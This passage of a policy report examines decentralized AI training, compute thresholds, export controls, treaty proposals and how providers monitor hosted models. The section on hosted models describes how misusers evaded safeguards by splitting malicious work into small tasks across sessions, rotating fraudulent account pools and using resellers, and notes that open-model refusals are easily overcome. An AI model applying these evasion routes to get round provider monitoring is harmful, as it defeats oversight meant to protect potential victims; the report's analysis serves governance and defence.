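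The Pluralis-8B training run used weaker hardware. Avraham and colleagues report that it lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and that 330 outside machines took part at various times, with no more than about 60 at once. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but training continued. For each unit of available computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have.

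The model learned nearly as well as a reference model that Pluralis trained in a data center. But the reference model used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't show whether compression did any harm. The comparison also covered less than half of the run.

The contributors' machines weren't typical home computers, either. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM and a 703-megabit-per-second internet connection, and 22% used a data center graphics card. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* acknowledges its runs include machines rented from cloud companies and GPU marketplaces as well as home computers.

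The run was open to strangers, but Pluralis still coordinated it. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of the model and four machines in each of the five middle stages. If its machines were all equally powerful, it supplied about 56% of the computing power. It also screened newcomers and could expel a machine by refusing to renew its credentials.

The number of participants in a run is a poor measure of how much computation it uses. In 2025, Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards to train a 7.5-billion-weight model on 37 billion tokens. Covenant's run used nearly 300 times as much computation, with about 17 sites at a time and eight or more chips at each. Pluralis finished a 13-billion-weight run in September 2026, but it was a systems test and used only 62 billion tokens.

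### Will internet runs catch up?

When Epoch AI published its forecast in December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs had grown about fivefold. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which fits a gap of about 2,000-fold. On either estimate, internet training would catch up around 2031.

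In the forecast's first year, training over the internet has grown far more slowly than predicted. Twentyfold growth from Consilience would have produced a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B, apparently the largest run finished so far, used less than a tenth of that. One large project could still restore the trend, although twentyfold growth was much easier to sustain when the runs were tiny.

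Epoch AI thinks the trend will end mainly because the networks won't find enough hardware. It uses two earlier projects to estimate how large they could get. One of them, Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, 100 days of training would take 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 4% of Grok 4's training computation. Covenant's own figures imply that its network averaged around 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 1/35 of Folding@home's peak.

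Bitcoin pays the owners of its machines, and its network is far bigger. Those machines can't train AI models, but Epoch AI values them at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data center of roughly one gigawatt. A training network of that size could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as much as Grok 4 used. But if frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will pass that level a little over a year after Grok 4 and reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP after five years, about 500 times that network's capacity. Even if computation per dollar rises 1.4-fold each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a network built for the same money would still fall short by a factor of nearly 100.

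From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 and that the present growth could last three to six years. That period seems too long, because at 20-fold a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. Growth would therefore have to slow well before the gap closed. This strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that internet training won't reach the frontier this decade.

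In *Decentralized Training Looms*, written at Pluralis, Long (2024) defends training over the internet but agrees that volunteers alone can't compete. He notes that the chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 had about a hundred times the computing power of Folding@home at its peak (his figure for that peak is half Epoch AI's). But he thinks a network that pays its contributors could outgrow any company. Bitcoin mining used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly seventy times the power he estimated for Meta's chips.

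Long measures Bitcoin in watts and Epoch AI measures it in dollars, which explains most of their disagreement. A gigawatt of AI chips costs far more than a gigawatt of mining machines, so the money that built a 17-gigawatt mining network would buy only about one gigawatt of AI chips. Companies have also grown since 2024, and SpaceX's planned campus in Arizona would alone draw up to 6 gigawatts.

Long adds that scattered machines can use cheap local power, need no data center cooling and may otherwise sit idle. But he thinks quality matters more than price, because customers will choose the best model even if it cost more to train. This helps his case only if a network can become larger than its competitors. Otherwise, customers will choose the companies with the biggest data centers for the same reason.

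A slowdown at the frontier would help the networks keep up. Epoch AI also expects better algorithms and cheaper chips to keep internet-trained models from falling too far behind. If they do, rules that cover only large data centers could miss capable models.

### Who pays?

Many people seem willing to lend a machine. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 internet addresses that tried to join the Pluralis-8B run, 404 of which never got in. But a few hundred machines draw far less than a gigawatt, and owners of expensive chips can rent them out instead of lending them.

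Covenant's training run used Bittensor, a network that rewards participants with cryptocurrency tokens. Paying strangers requires checking that they did the work, so a validator tested whether each update improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. It also checked that the update helped more with the text assigned to the participant than with other text, which made copying someone else's work less profitable. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator selected 17.

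The tokens have value only while people trust the network. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after presenting the model, and alleged that co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the supposedly decentralized network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Bittensor's token fell 15%. Covenant AI also accused Steeves of suspending its token payments, which he said he had no power to do, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

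Pluralis proposes to pay contributors from what the model earns. If anyone can download the finished weights, any company can host the model, and the people who trained it may get nothing. Pluralis therefore wants to keep the model in pieces, so that no participant has all the weights and customers have to pay the network to use it. Its 2026 run didn't fully keep the weights split up, because Pluralis had machines in every stage and regularly saved copies of their weights. The plan also gives up open weights, which for many supporters are one of the main attractions of internet training.

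A network that keeps the weights on separate machines must also run the model over the internet, with each token passing through every stage. When Toth and Oprisa split a model of ordinary design across three distant machines, it generated only 2.8 tokens a second. BlockTrain, which generates a whole passage in one pass, produced more than 250 at similar sizes. But those tests and their largest test, at 75.8 billion weights, used random weights, so they measured speed and not text quality.

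Donors can also pay for open models directly. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on computing time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. The model has 535 billion weights, uses 23 billion for each token, and was due to finish pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on December 1, 2026. The run requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. The project publishes its code, experiments and training logs, so it offers much of the openness that draws people to internet training, and a donor who can provide that many chips in one place has little reason to spread them out.

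## Laws and treaty proposals that rely on concentrated computing

Some laws and treaty proposals for governing compute depend on a few companies keeping the chips in a few large data centers, while others would still work if the chips were scattered.

### Why hardware is easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute governance. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody has a good way to measure researchers' talent. Hardware is easier to oversee because governments can detect it, count it and block access to it, and because few companies make it.

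Large clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up how fast each one is. Their supply is also concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

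Of the four properties, only detectability depends directly on large sites. The concentration of suppliers depends on chip factories, so it would remain even if every chip had a different owner. Exclusion and counting are possible with any chip, but they help a government only if it knows who owns the chips, which is much easier with twenty owners than with a million.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some data centers could be underground or inside other industrial buildings, that finding one doesn't reveal what its chips are computing, and that decentralized training could make training harder to detect. They still think governments need to regulate training as well as use. A copy of a finished model can run on little hardware, so no regulator can expect to find every copy. If a model helps someone design a dangerous virus, the harm can spread far beyond the computer it ran on.

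### The thresholds in force

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, on the assumption that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

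A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. The provider can know this before training starts, because developers reserve chips in advance. It may argue that the model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Its AI Act help page lists powers to request information, examine a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model, but describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Commission's first choice. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission may lack the staff to use these powers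 fully. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

The system also relies on providers to calculate their own totals, and the guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

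California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did the federal order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Developers whose models exceed it must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Because of the revenue test, a volunteer network would not have to publish a framework, however large its model.

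### Two training runs against the thresholds

The Commission's guidelines estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If it achieves half of that, as the guidelines assume in their examples, it does about 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, would need 117,000 H100s for 100 days, while INTELLECT-1's run of 6 × 10²² FLOP would need 14 for the same period.

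The table compares both runs with the laws in force and with a much stricter treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ | INTELLECT-1 (6 × 10²²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed treaty: approval and monitoring | 10²² | 2 or 3 | 50,000 times over | 6 times over |
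| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ | 23 | 5,000 times over | Below |
| Proposed treaty: ban | 10²⁴ | 234 | 500 times over | Below |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2,340 | 50 times over | Below |
| California: SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 23,400 | 5 times over | Below |

INTELLECT-1 is below every threshold in force, but the model is so weak that this is hardly a failure of the law. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, is above the EU's lower threshold. Epoch AI estimates that a network with Folding@home's peak computing power could exceed the EU's higher threshold in a 100-day run.

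Kimi K3 is a more pressing case. If it took nearly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk. The Act's open-source exemptions don't cover models in that category, so Moonshot would have the same duties as a closed developer. A company that downloads and adapts K3 would have far fewer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For K3, that would be nearly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than K2.5's whole training run used.

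### A fixed number while models change

Any fixed threshold goes out of date as training runs grow, because more models cross it that are nowhere near the frontier. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, but 10²⁵ apparently still applies.

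Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, the amount used to train INTELLECT-1, in less than five years. Raising the threshold would exempt models that no longer matter much, but it would also exempt more capable ones. Regulators should raise it over time if they are worried about whichever models are most advanced at the time, but lower it if they are worried about a specific dangerous ability.

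Training thresholds also leave out the growing amount of computation done after training. K3 needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, two for each weight it uses. An agent that writes a million tokens while working on a hard problem therefore uses 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A hundred million such tasks would use as much computation as K3's training but would not count toward the threshold.

This extra computation can improve results. A company that can afford a hundred attempts at each problem, and has a good way to pick the best, may solve problems that a company making one attempt cannot. A training threshold treats the two companies identically because they use the same model, and this would be true however concentrated computing was.

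The EU's rules cover part of this gap. They count the computation a developer uses to generate private training data as training compute, including for data it discards. They also require providers to keep assessing risks for as long as a model is on the market. But when a developer distills a large model into a small one, the large model's training doesn't count, so the total can understate the computation behind the small model's abilities. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission, treats training compute as a proxy for capability and examines how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared runs.

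Concentrated hardware could still help a government oversee heavy use of AI. A company that runs a hundred million long tasks has to own a large data center or rent space in one. But a rule based on this would have to count the computation used to run models, which neither the EU's threshold nor California's does.

### Export controls and chip location

Export controls depend mainly on there being few chip suppliers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules define restricted chips by performance and were meant to leave most consumer hardware unrestricted. The details have changed often. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A rule that Washington announced in November 2026 addresses Chinese companies' remote use of advanced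 chips in other countries.

The controls have probably slowed China's construction of large AI data centers, as the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 suggests. But they can also speed up Chinese chipmaking. Sastry and colleagues cite the advanced chip that Huawei put in a phone in 2023 as a reason to worry about this, though they add that China had sought independence long before the controls. If Huawei can eventually supply enough good chips, the United States will lose much of its control over China's supply, though China's own government would still have a concentrated industry to regulate.

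Export controls also rely on a government being able to learn what happens to a chip after its sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls provide no way to confirm who is using a chip or to notice when a buyer ships it to another country. Location checks are meant to fill this gap. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Timing replies to several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

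Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require location checks on advanced chips that US companies export. Nvidia developed optional software for such checks the same year. A location check can show that a chip is still in the country that bought it, but it doesn't identify who is renting the chip or what it is computing.

### Duties on cloud companies

Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of what a regulator would want to know, including the type of chip, the hours of use and the network connections. The revoked US order required these companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' very large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a company adds up each customer's chip-hours and gets a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking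 at the customer's data or code. The November 2026 rule on remote use also depends on such records, because a company can't refuse to rent chips to Chinese customers unless it knows who its customers are.

Software can help identify AI training. In one test, it distinguished training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms if large training runs were rare. Suppose a cloud company handles 10,000 jobs, 100 of them large training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. The test result also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such software against customers trying to evade detection.

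Legal duties on cloud companies don't cover a company that runs its own chips in its own building. They also work less well when a customer uses several providers that don't share information. Both limits matter more as hosting spreads from a few large cloud companies to many smaller ones.

### Proposals for a treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go much further than any current law. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors runs above 10²². Many current open-weight models exceed the limit, including DeepSeek-R1 (around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and GPT-OSS-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). People could keep using such models but could not train new ones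 at that scale.

To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size running at half its peak speed would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would give inspectors plenty of time to find it. The limit would also affect people who only run models. K3 needs a server with eight of the newest chips. Each is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the server would count as about 18 H100s, and every host of K3 would have to accept monitoring.

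Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Chips would report their computation to national authorities and the new agency. The agency would oversee the running of models as well as their training, and could lower the limits as algorithms improved. This would address the two weaknesses of a fixed training threshold, but would require permanent international oversight of ordinary AI services.

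A treaty needs much better verification than a domestic law because the parties don't trust one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification. These rely on security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people, for example through whistleblower programs. A country that defeated one approach would still have to defeat the others. However, many of the technologies are untested or don't exist yet.

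The main missing technology is a reliable meter on the chip. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but these were designed for debugging and are vulnerable to tampering. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, using less than 1% of an H100's area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough. If chip companies started now, the mechanisms would reach that point between 2032 and the end of 2034. The paper argues that it may be enough for tampering to leave visible evidence, as it does with the seals that IAEA inspectors use, even if the meter can be defeated.

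Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They also admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, reduce America's lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Delay would make it harder to enforce, because there would be more chips, with more owners. If a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would also have to control its use, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures.

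### When training spreads out

Training across multiple sites makes the hardware harder to detect but barely changes who owns it. The revoked US order required companies to report any cluster in a single data center capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Splitting hardware among smaller sites can weaken such a rule, but a rule based on the computing used in a whole training run still applies if someone knows the total. The difference may matter little at the largest scales, since an average site in Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site run would have about 160,000 chips, enough to exceed the order's reporting threshold on its own.

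Lennart Heim, who worked with Sastry on the case for compute governance, and Konstantin Pilz consider fears about multi-site training overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run, even one split across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. A secret developer would have to pay for many large sites and lay a lot of fiber between them, which would attract attention. Reinforcement learning could weaken this argument, because much of the work needs neither huge sites nor fast connections. But it would still need a great many chips, so tracking purchases should remain useful for longer than looking for fiber.

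Decentralized training is a bigger problem. Kryś and colleagues write that an authority would have to find many ordinary machines instead of a few data centers. If participants coordinated directly with one another, the network could reorganize when some of them left, and there would be no single operator to order to stop. They add that the network could supply capable models if today's open-weight developers stopped publishing theirs. Kryś and colleagues have no firm view on whether this would be bad overall, because shared models could also prevent a few companies from gaining too much power.

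Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain partly effective. New training methods reduce how often chips must communicate, but not how many chips a frontier model needs. Large companies can adopt the same methods, and they have more and better chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments also consider controls on memory speed and on the networking equipment inside servers, both of which affect how useful a chip is for training.

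The table combines these points. It shows control over the model's development and use for the first three arrangements, and control over the training run for the last two.

| Lever | Hosted service | Personal devices | Many hosts | Multi-site training | Decentralized training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds | Strong: the developer is known, though its later computation doesn't count | Reach the developer before release, but not the user | Reach the developer; hosts have few duties unless they change the model substantially | Strong: the total counts, wherever the chips are | Weak: most runs are too small, and some may have no responsible company |
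| Export controls | Strong: they limit the supply of chips | Weak: most consumer chips are outside them | Partial: they limit new hosts, but not copies of the weights | Strong: the run still needs many advanced chips | Partial: they limit scale, but older and consumer chips remain available |
| Chip location checks | Useful for exported chips | Little use | Useful for exported chips, but don't identify the user | Useful: each site's chips can report | Partial: only newer data center chips would have them |
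| Duties on cloud companies | Strong where the developer rents | None | Partial: companies with their own servers fall outside | Strong where the developer rents | Partial: some participants rent machines |
| Treaty with chip limits | Strong if inspectors have access | Weak: most machines are below the limit | Strong for large models, weak for small ones | Strong if inspectors can locate the chips | Uncertain: it depends on finding participants below the limit |

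All of these measures are weakest on personal devices. A rule can affect a model before its release, and a chip shortage can affect the price of a laptop, but no measure lets a government see what a laptop's owner is doing with a model.

### The case against governing AI through hardware

Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at Georgia Tech, rejects the whole approach. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), he argues that AI is not one technology but many applications of a worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software, so a government that tried to control AI in general would have to control all four. He prefers rules for specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, where legislators can identify the harm and the people responsible.

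Sastry and colleagues report another objection, that if developers needed a license to use large amounts of compute, established companies could influence the rules and keep rivals out. They also accept that training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and that direct tests of capability could support better rules.

They respond to the charge of overreach by arguing that compute governance should cover a narrow class of hardware. They write that regulating every use of AI is neither feasible nor desirable. A frontier training run needs chips that almost no household owns, so a government can oversee it without inspecting personal computers. They also argue that rules for specific uses would come too late for the most severe risks, because someone could steal a model's weights or misuse the model where no regulator could see.

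This answers Mueller well for the laws now in force. SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules mostly require documents, tests and security from a small number of companies, and governments can enforce them without controlling the internet. It is less convincing for a treaty meant to last for decades. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that requires 16 H100s would require only one about two and a half years later. To keep that capability out of unmonitored hands, governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it reached consumer machines.

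Scher and colleagues recognize this problem and say monitoring consumer computers would be undesirable even if it were possible. They propose restricting research that makes AI more efficient, and using interviews and intelligence gathering to check that researchers comply. That would protect the hardware limit but also extend government control from chips to ideas, which is close to the escalation Mueller warns about.

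## Watching how models are used: hosted services and downloaded models

Thresholds and chip rules mostly apply to training, but people do harm by using a model. A company that runs a model for its customers receives every request and can act on what it sees, whereas someone can run a downloaded copy without dealing with any company.

### What a provider can see and do

Anthropic looks for misuse of its Claude models in single messages and across many conversations. It describes programs called classifiers, which check users' requests and Claude's answers. Other software summarizes large numbers of conversations so investigators can look for patterns.

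Patterns of use matter because people can split a harmful project into pieces that look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an Iranian user built spying tools through free accounts across 16 organizations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less well when the user divided the work into small tasks over several sessions.

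Other cases were larger. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Two units tied to Iranian security agencies used 16 accounts for domestic surveillance, and one of them analyzed 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition accounts. In Kenya, a single account produced political posts in batches of 50 that imitated ordinary people's opinions. Anthropic found the account after a tip from OpenAI.

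Anthropic banned the accounts in all these cases. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Probably few of these bans were for hacking, since Anthropic based a study of a full year of cyber misuse on 832 banned accounts. About two-thirds of those 832 accounts had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The number of bans doesn't show how many misusers Anthropic missed or how many customers it banned by mistake.

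A provider can also change its service for everyone at once. After Chinese developers began collecting Claude's written reasoning to train their own models, Anthropic had Claude summarize its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Providers usually keep some records, which courts and police can demand.

### Withholding Claude Mythos

The surest way to prevent misuse of a hosted model is to limit who can use it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding security flaws for general release. Its Project Glasswing instead gave about 50 partners access so that they could fix important software first. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web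 browser.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the program to about 150 more organizations, which had to meet its security requirements.

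A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Within days, the US government ordered the company to suspend access over national security risks. Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 "trusted" US organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Fable 5 remained restricted at that point. By September, Anthropic was again describing Fable as generally available.

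The suspension could work because Anthropic's customers had no copies of the weights, which nobody could have recalled.

The November version, Mythos 5.2, is the same model as the public Fable 5.2, but without Fable's cyber and biology safeguards. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that security and life sciences organizations can apply for access through verification programs, and that large business customers can also get it through Anthropic's security product. Anthropic therefore now restricts who can use the model without those safeguards.

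Some evidence suggests that these restrictions help protect the model's abilities from copying. Anthropic says that researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to train their own model on Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems. They gave up because of Fable's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no such attempts against Mythos. One company's safeguards can therefore slow a competitor down, but the competitor may be able to learn much the same thing from other models.

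### What ends with the download

The table compares a developer that runs its own model, a company that hosts someone else's open weights, and a person who runs a copy privately.

| Power | Developer's own service | Independent host | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen requests and answers | Yes | Yes, if it chooses to | Only the owner can |
| Connect activity across accounts | Yes, within its service | Yes, among its own customers | No |
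| Ban a user | Yes, though the user may return under another name | Yes, but the user may find another host | No |
| Patch or withdraw the model | Yes, for everyone | Yes, for its own customers | Only the owner can |
| Limit access to chosen partners | Yes | Yes, for its own service | No |
| Answer legal demands for records | Yes, if it keeps them | Yes, if it keeps them | Investigators have to find the owner |

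Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training stays in the weights after a download. But it offers weak protection, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep trying to get around the refusals unnoticed, or retrain the model. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, as saying of the older open models many attackers use that "the safeguards are easy to overcome".

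Independent hosts matter most for models like Kimi K3, which need a data center server. A government could stop most use of K3 in its territory by ordering the hosts there to drop the model. Kryś and colleagues call this ability "shutdownability" and warn that a network of machines with no coordinator could eliminate it, for the use of models as well as their training. But even today's hosts would struggle to stop a determined user, who could divide a project among five hosts and leave each with a fifth of the evidence. The hosts would have to share information to see the whole project.

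No company hosts a small model that runs on a laptop, so the last chance to intervene is before its release. The White House's voluntary framework includes cyber-risk reviews of some closed models at that stage but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

One of Anthropic's cases involved both a hosted model and local ones. A consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to design a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, and can produce a dossier on the owner of any phone number without a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped Claude from contributing further. The finished system runs local models on the government's premises, so the ban did not affect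 it.

### Cheap models and borrowed accounts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. In NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three officials linked the rise to attack software that runs on AI agents. According to CyberScoop, they said attackers combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to hosted models. The damage ranged from outages to attackers taking control of systems.

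None of the weaknesses were new, and the NCSC thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attacks were also easy to detect, though this could change if developers of the attack software started to prioritize stealth. Loui told a conference that in one attack on an Argentine healthcare organization, an AI agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes, with very little instruction from the attacker.

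In its account, the NCSC doesn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access. The split matters for policy because limiting open weights could help only with the first group, and stricter checks on customers only with the second.

Resold access is a serious problem for the providers of hosted models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but it attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba allegedly used two large pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Criminals can also pose as a legitimate customer. One group of hackers stole a company's access key for a hosted AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

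Resellers also make usage patterns harder to interpret, since one account may carry requests from hundreds of unrelated people. Anthropic looks for signs that accounts belong to the same reselling network, tries to identify the organization behind them, and can require users to prove their identity. These measures make misuse harder, but a provider can only ban accounts, and a banned user may already have another one.

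### Central machines that nobody can read

Even a provider that knows its customers may be unable to see what they do, as with Apple's privacy system, Private Cloud Compute. In the design Apple published in 2024, a phone encrypts each request so that only certain servers can open it. Before sending the request, the phone checks that those servers are running software that Apple has listed publicly and outside researchers can inspect. The servers delete the request after answering it, and they have no tool for staff to look inside while they run. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.

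Apple could still shut the service down, replace the model, or put a classifier inside the sealed servers that refuses harmful requests without reporting them to anyone. Outside researchers could see the classifier in the software, so Apple would have trouble adding one in secret.

Apple gives up the ability to investigate. Its staff could not connect a hundred harmless-looking requests to one harmful project, recognize the same person behind several accounts from what they ask, or give a court the text of a conversation. Anthropic caught most of its cases through this kind of investigation. A government that wants AI to stay in data centers because they are easy to monitor should therefore ask what the operators can see. If sealed services became standard, much centralized AI use would be about as private as use on a laptop.

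Sealed services are better suited to work that offers little to an attacker, such as summarizing a user's own messages. A provider could seal that kind of service and still monitor agents that can spend hours probing networks, which would be far more useful to an attacker. But it would have to refuse the more dangerous tasks on the sealed service, because it could not investigate them afterward.

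### The case against concentration

Central control has mostly looked useful so far because the examples have involved criminals and spies. The same powers are troubling when a company or government abuses them or makes mistakes.

A company that can ban hackers from its model can also ban any other customer, and a ban could ruin a business that has built its products around that model. Because the company can patch the model overnight, it can also change what the model tells millions of people about an election or the company's competitors. States have similar power over companies. The June order took Anthropic's best models away from customers who had done nothing wrong, and only selected American organizations later regained access to Mythos. Hospitals and power companies outside the United States had to wait, while attackers could already download capable models. Kryś and colleagues note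 that wide access to AI could help protect individuals and nations from losing economic and political power.

The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* emphasizes this dependence. It argues that nobody should have to rely entirely on one private company to determine the security of international infrastructure, and that strong open models make it easier for others to judge how dangerous a closed model is. It also predicts that if one country banned open models, the best ones would come from elsewhere and that country would lose its influence over them.

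Concentration also makes failures happen together. To illustrate Ahn's point about shared blind spots, suppose that ten banks use AI to judge a rare kind of risk, and that each model has a 1% chance of getting it badly wrong. The chance that all ten banks make the mistake is one in 10²⁰ if they use ten models that fail independently, but one in a hundred if they share one model. The average number of banks that get it wrong is the same in both cases, but the financial system can survive one failed bank much more easily than ten.

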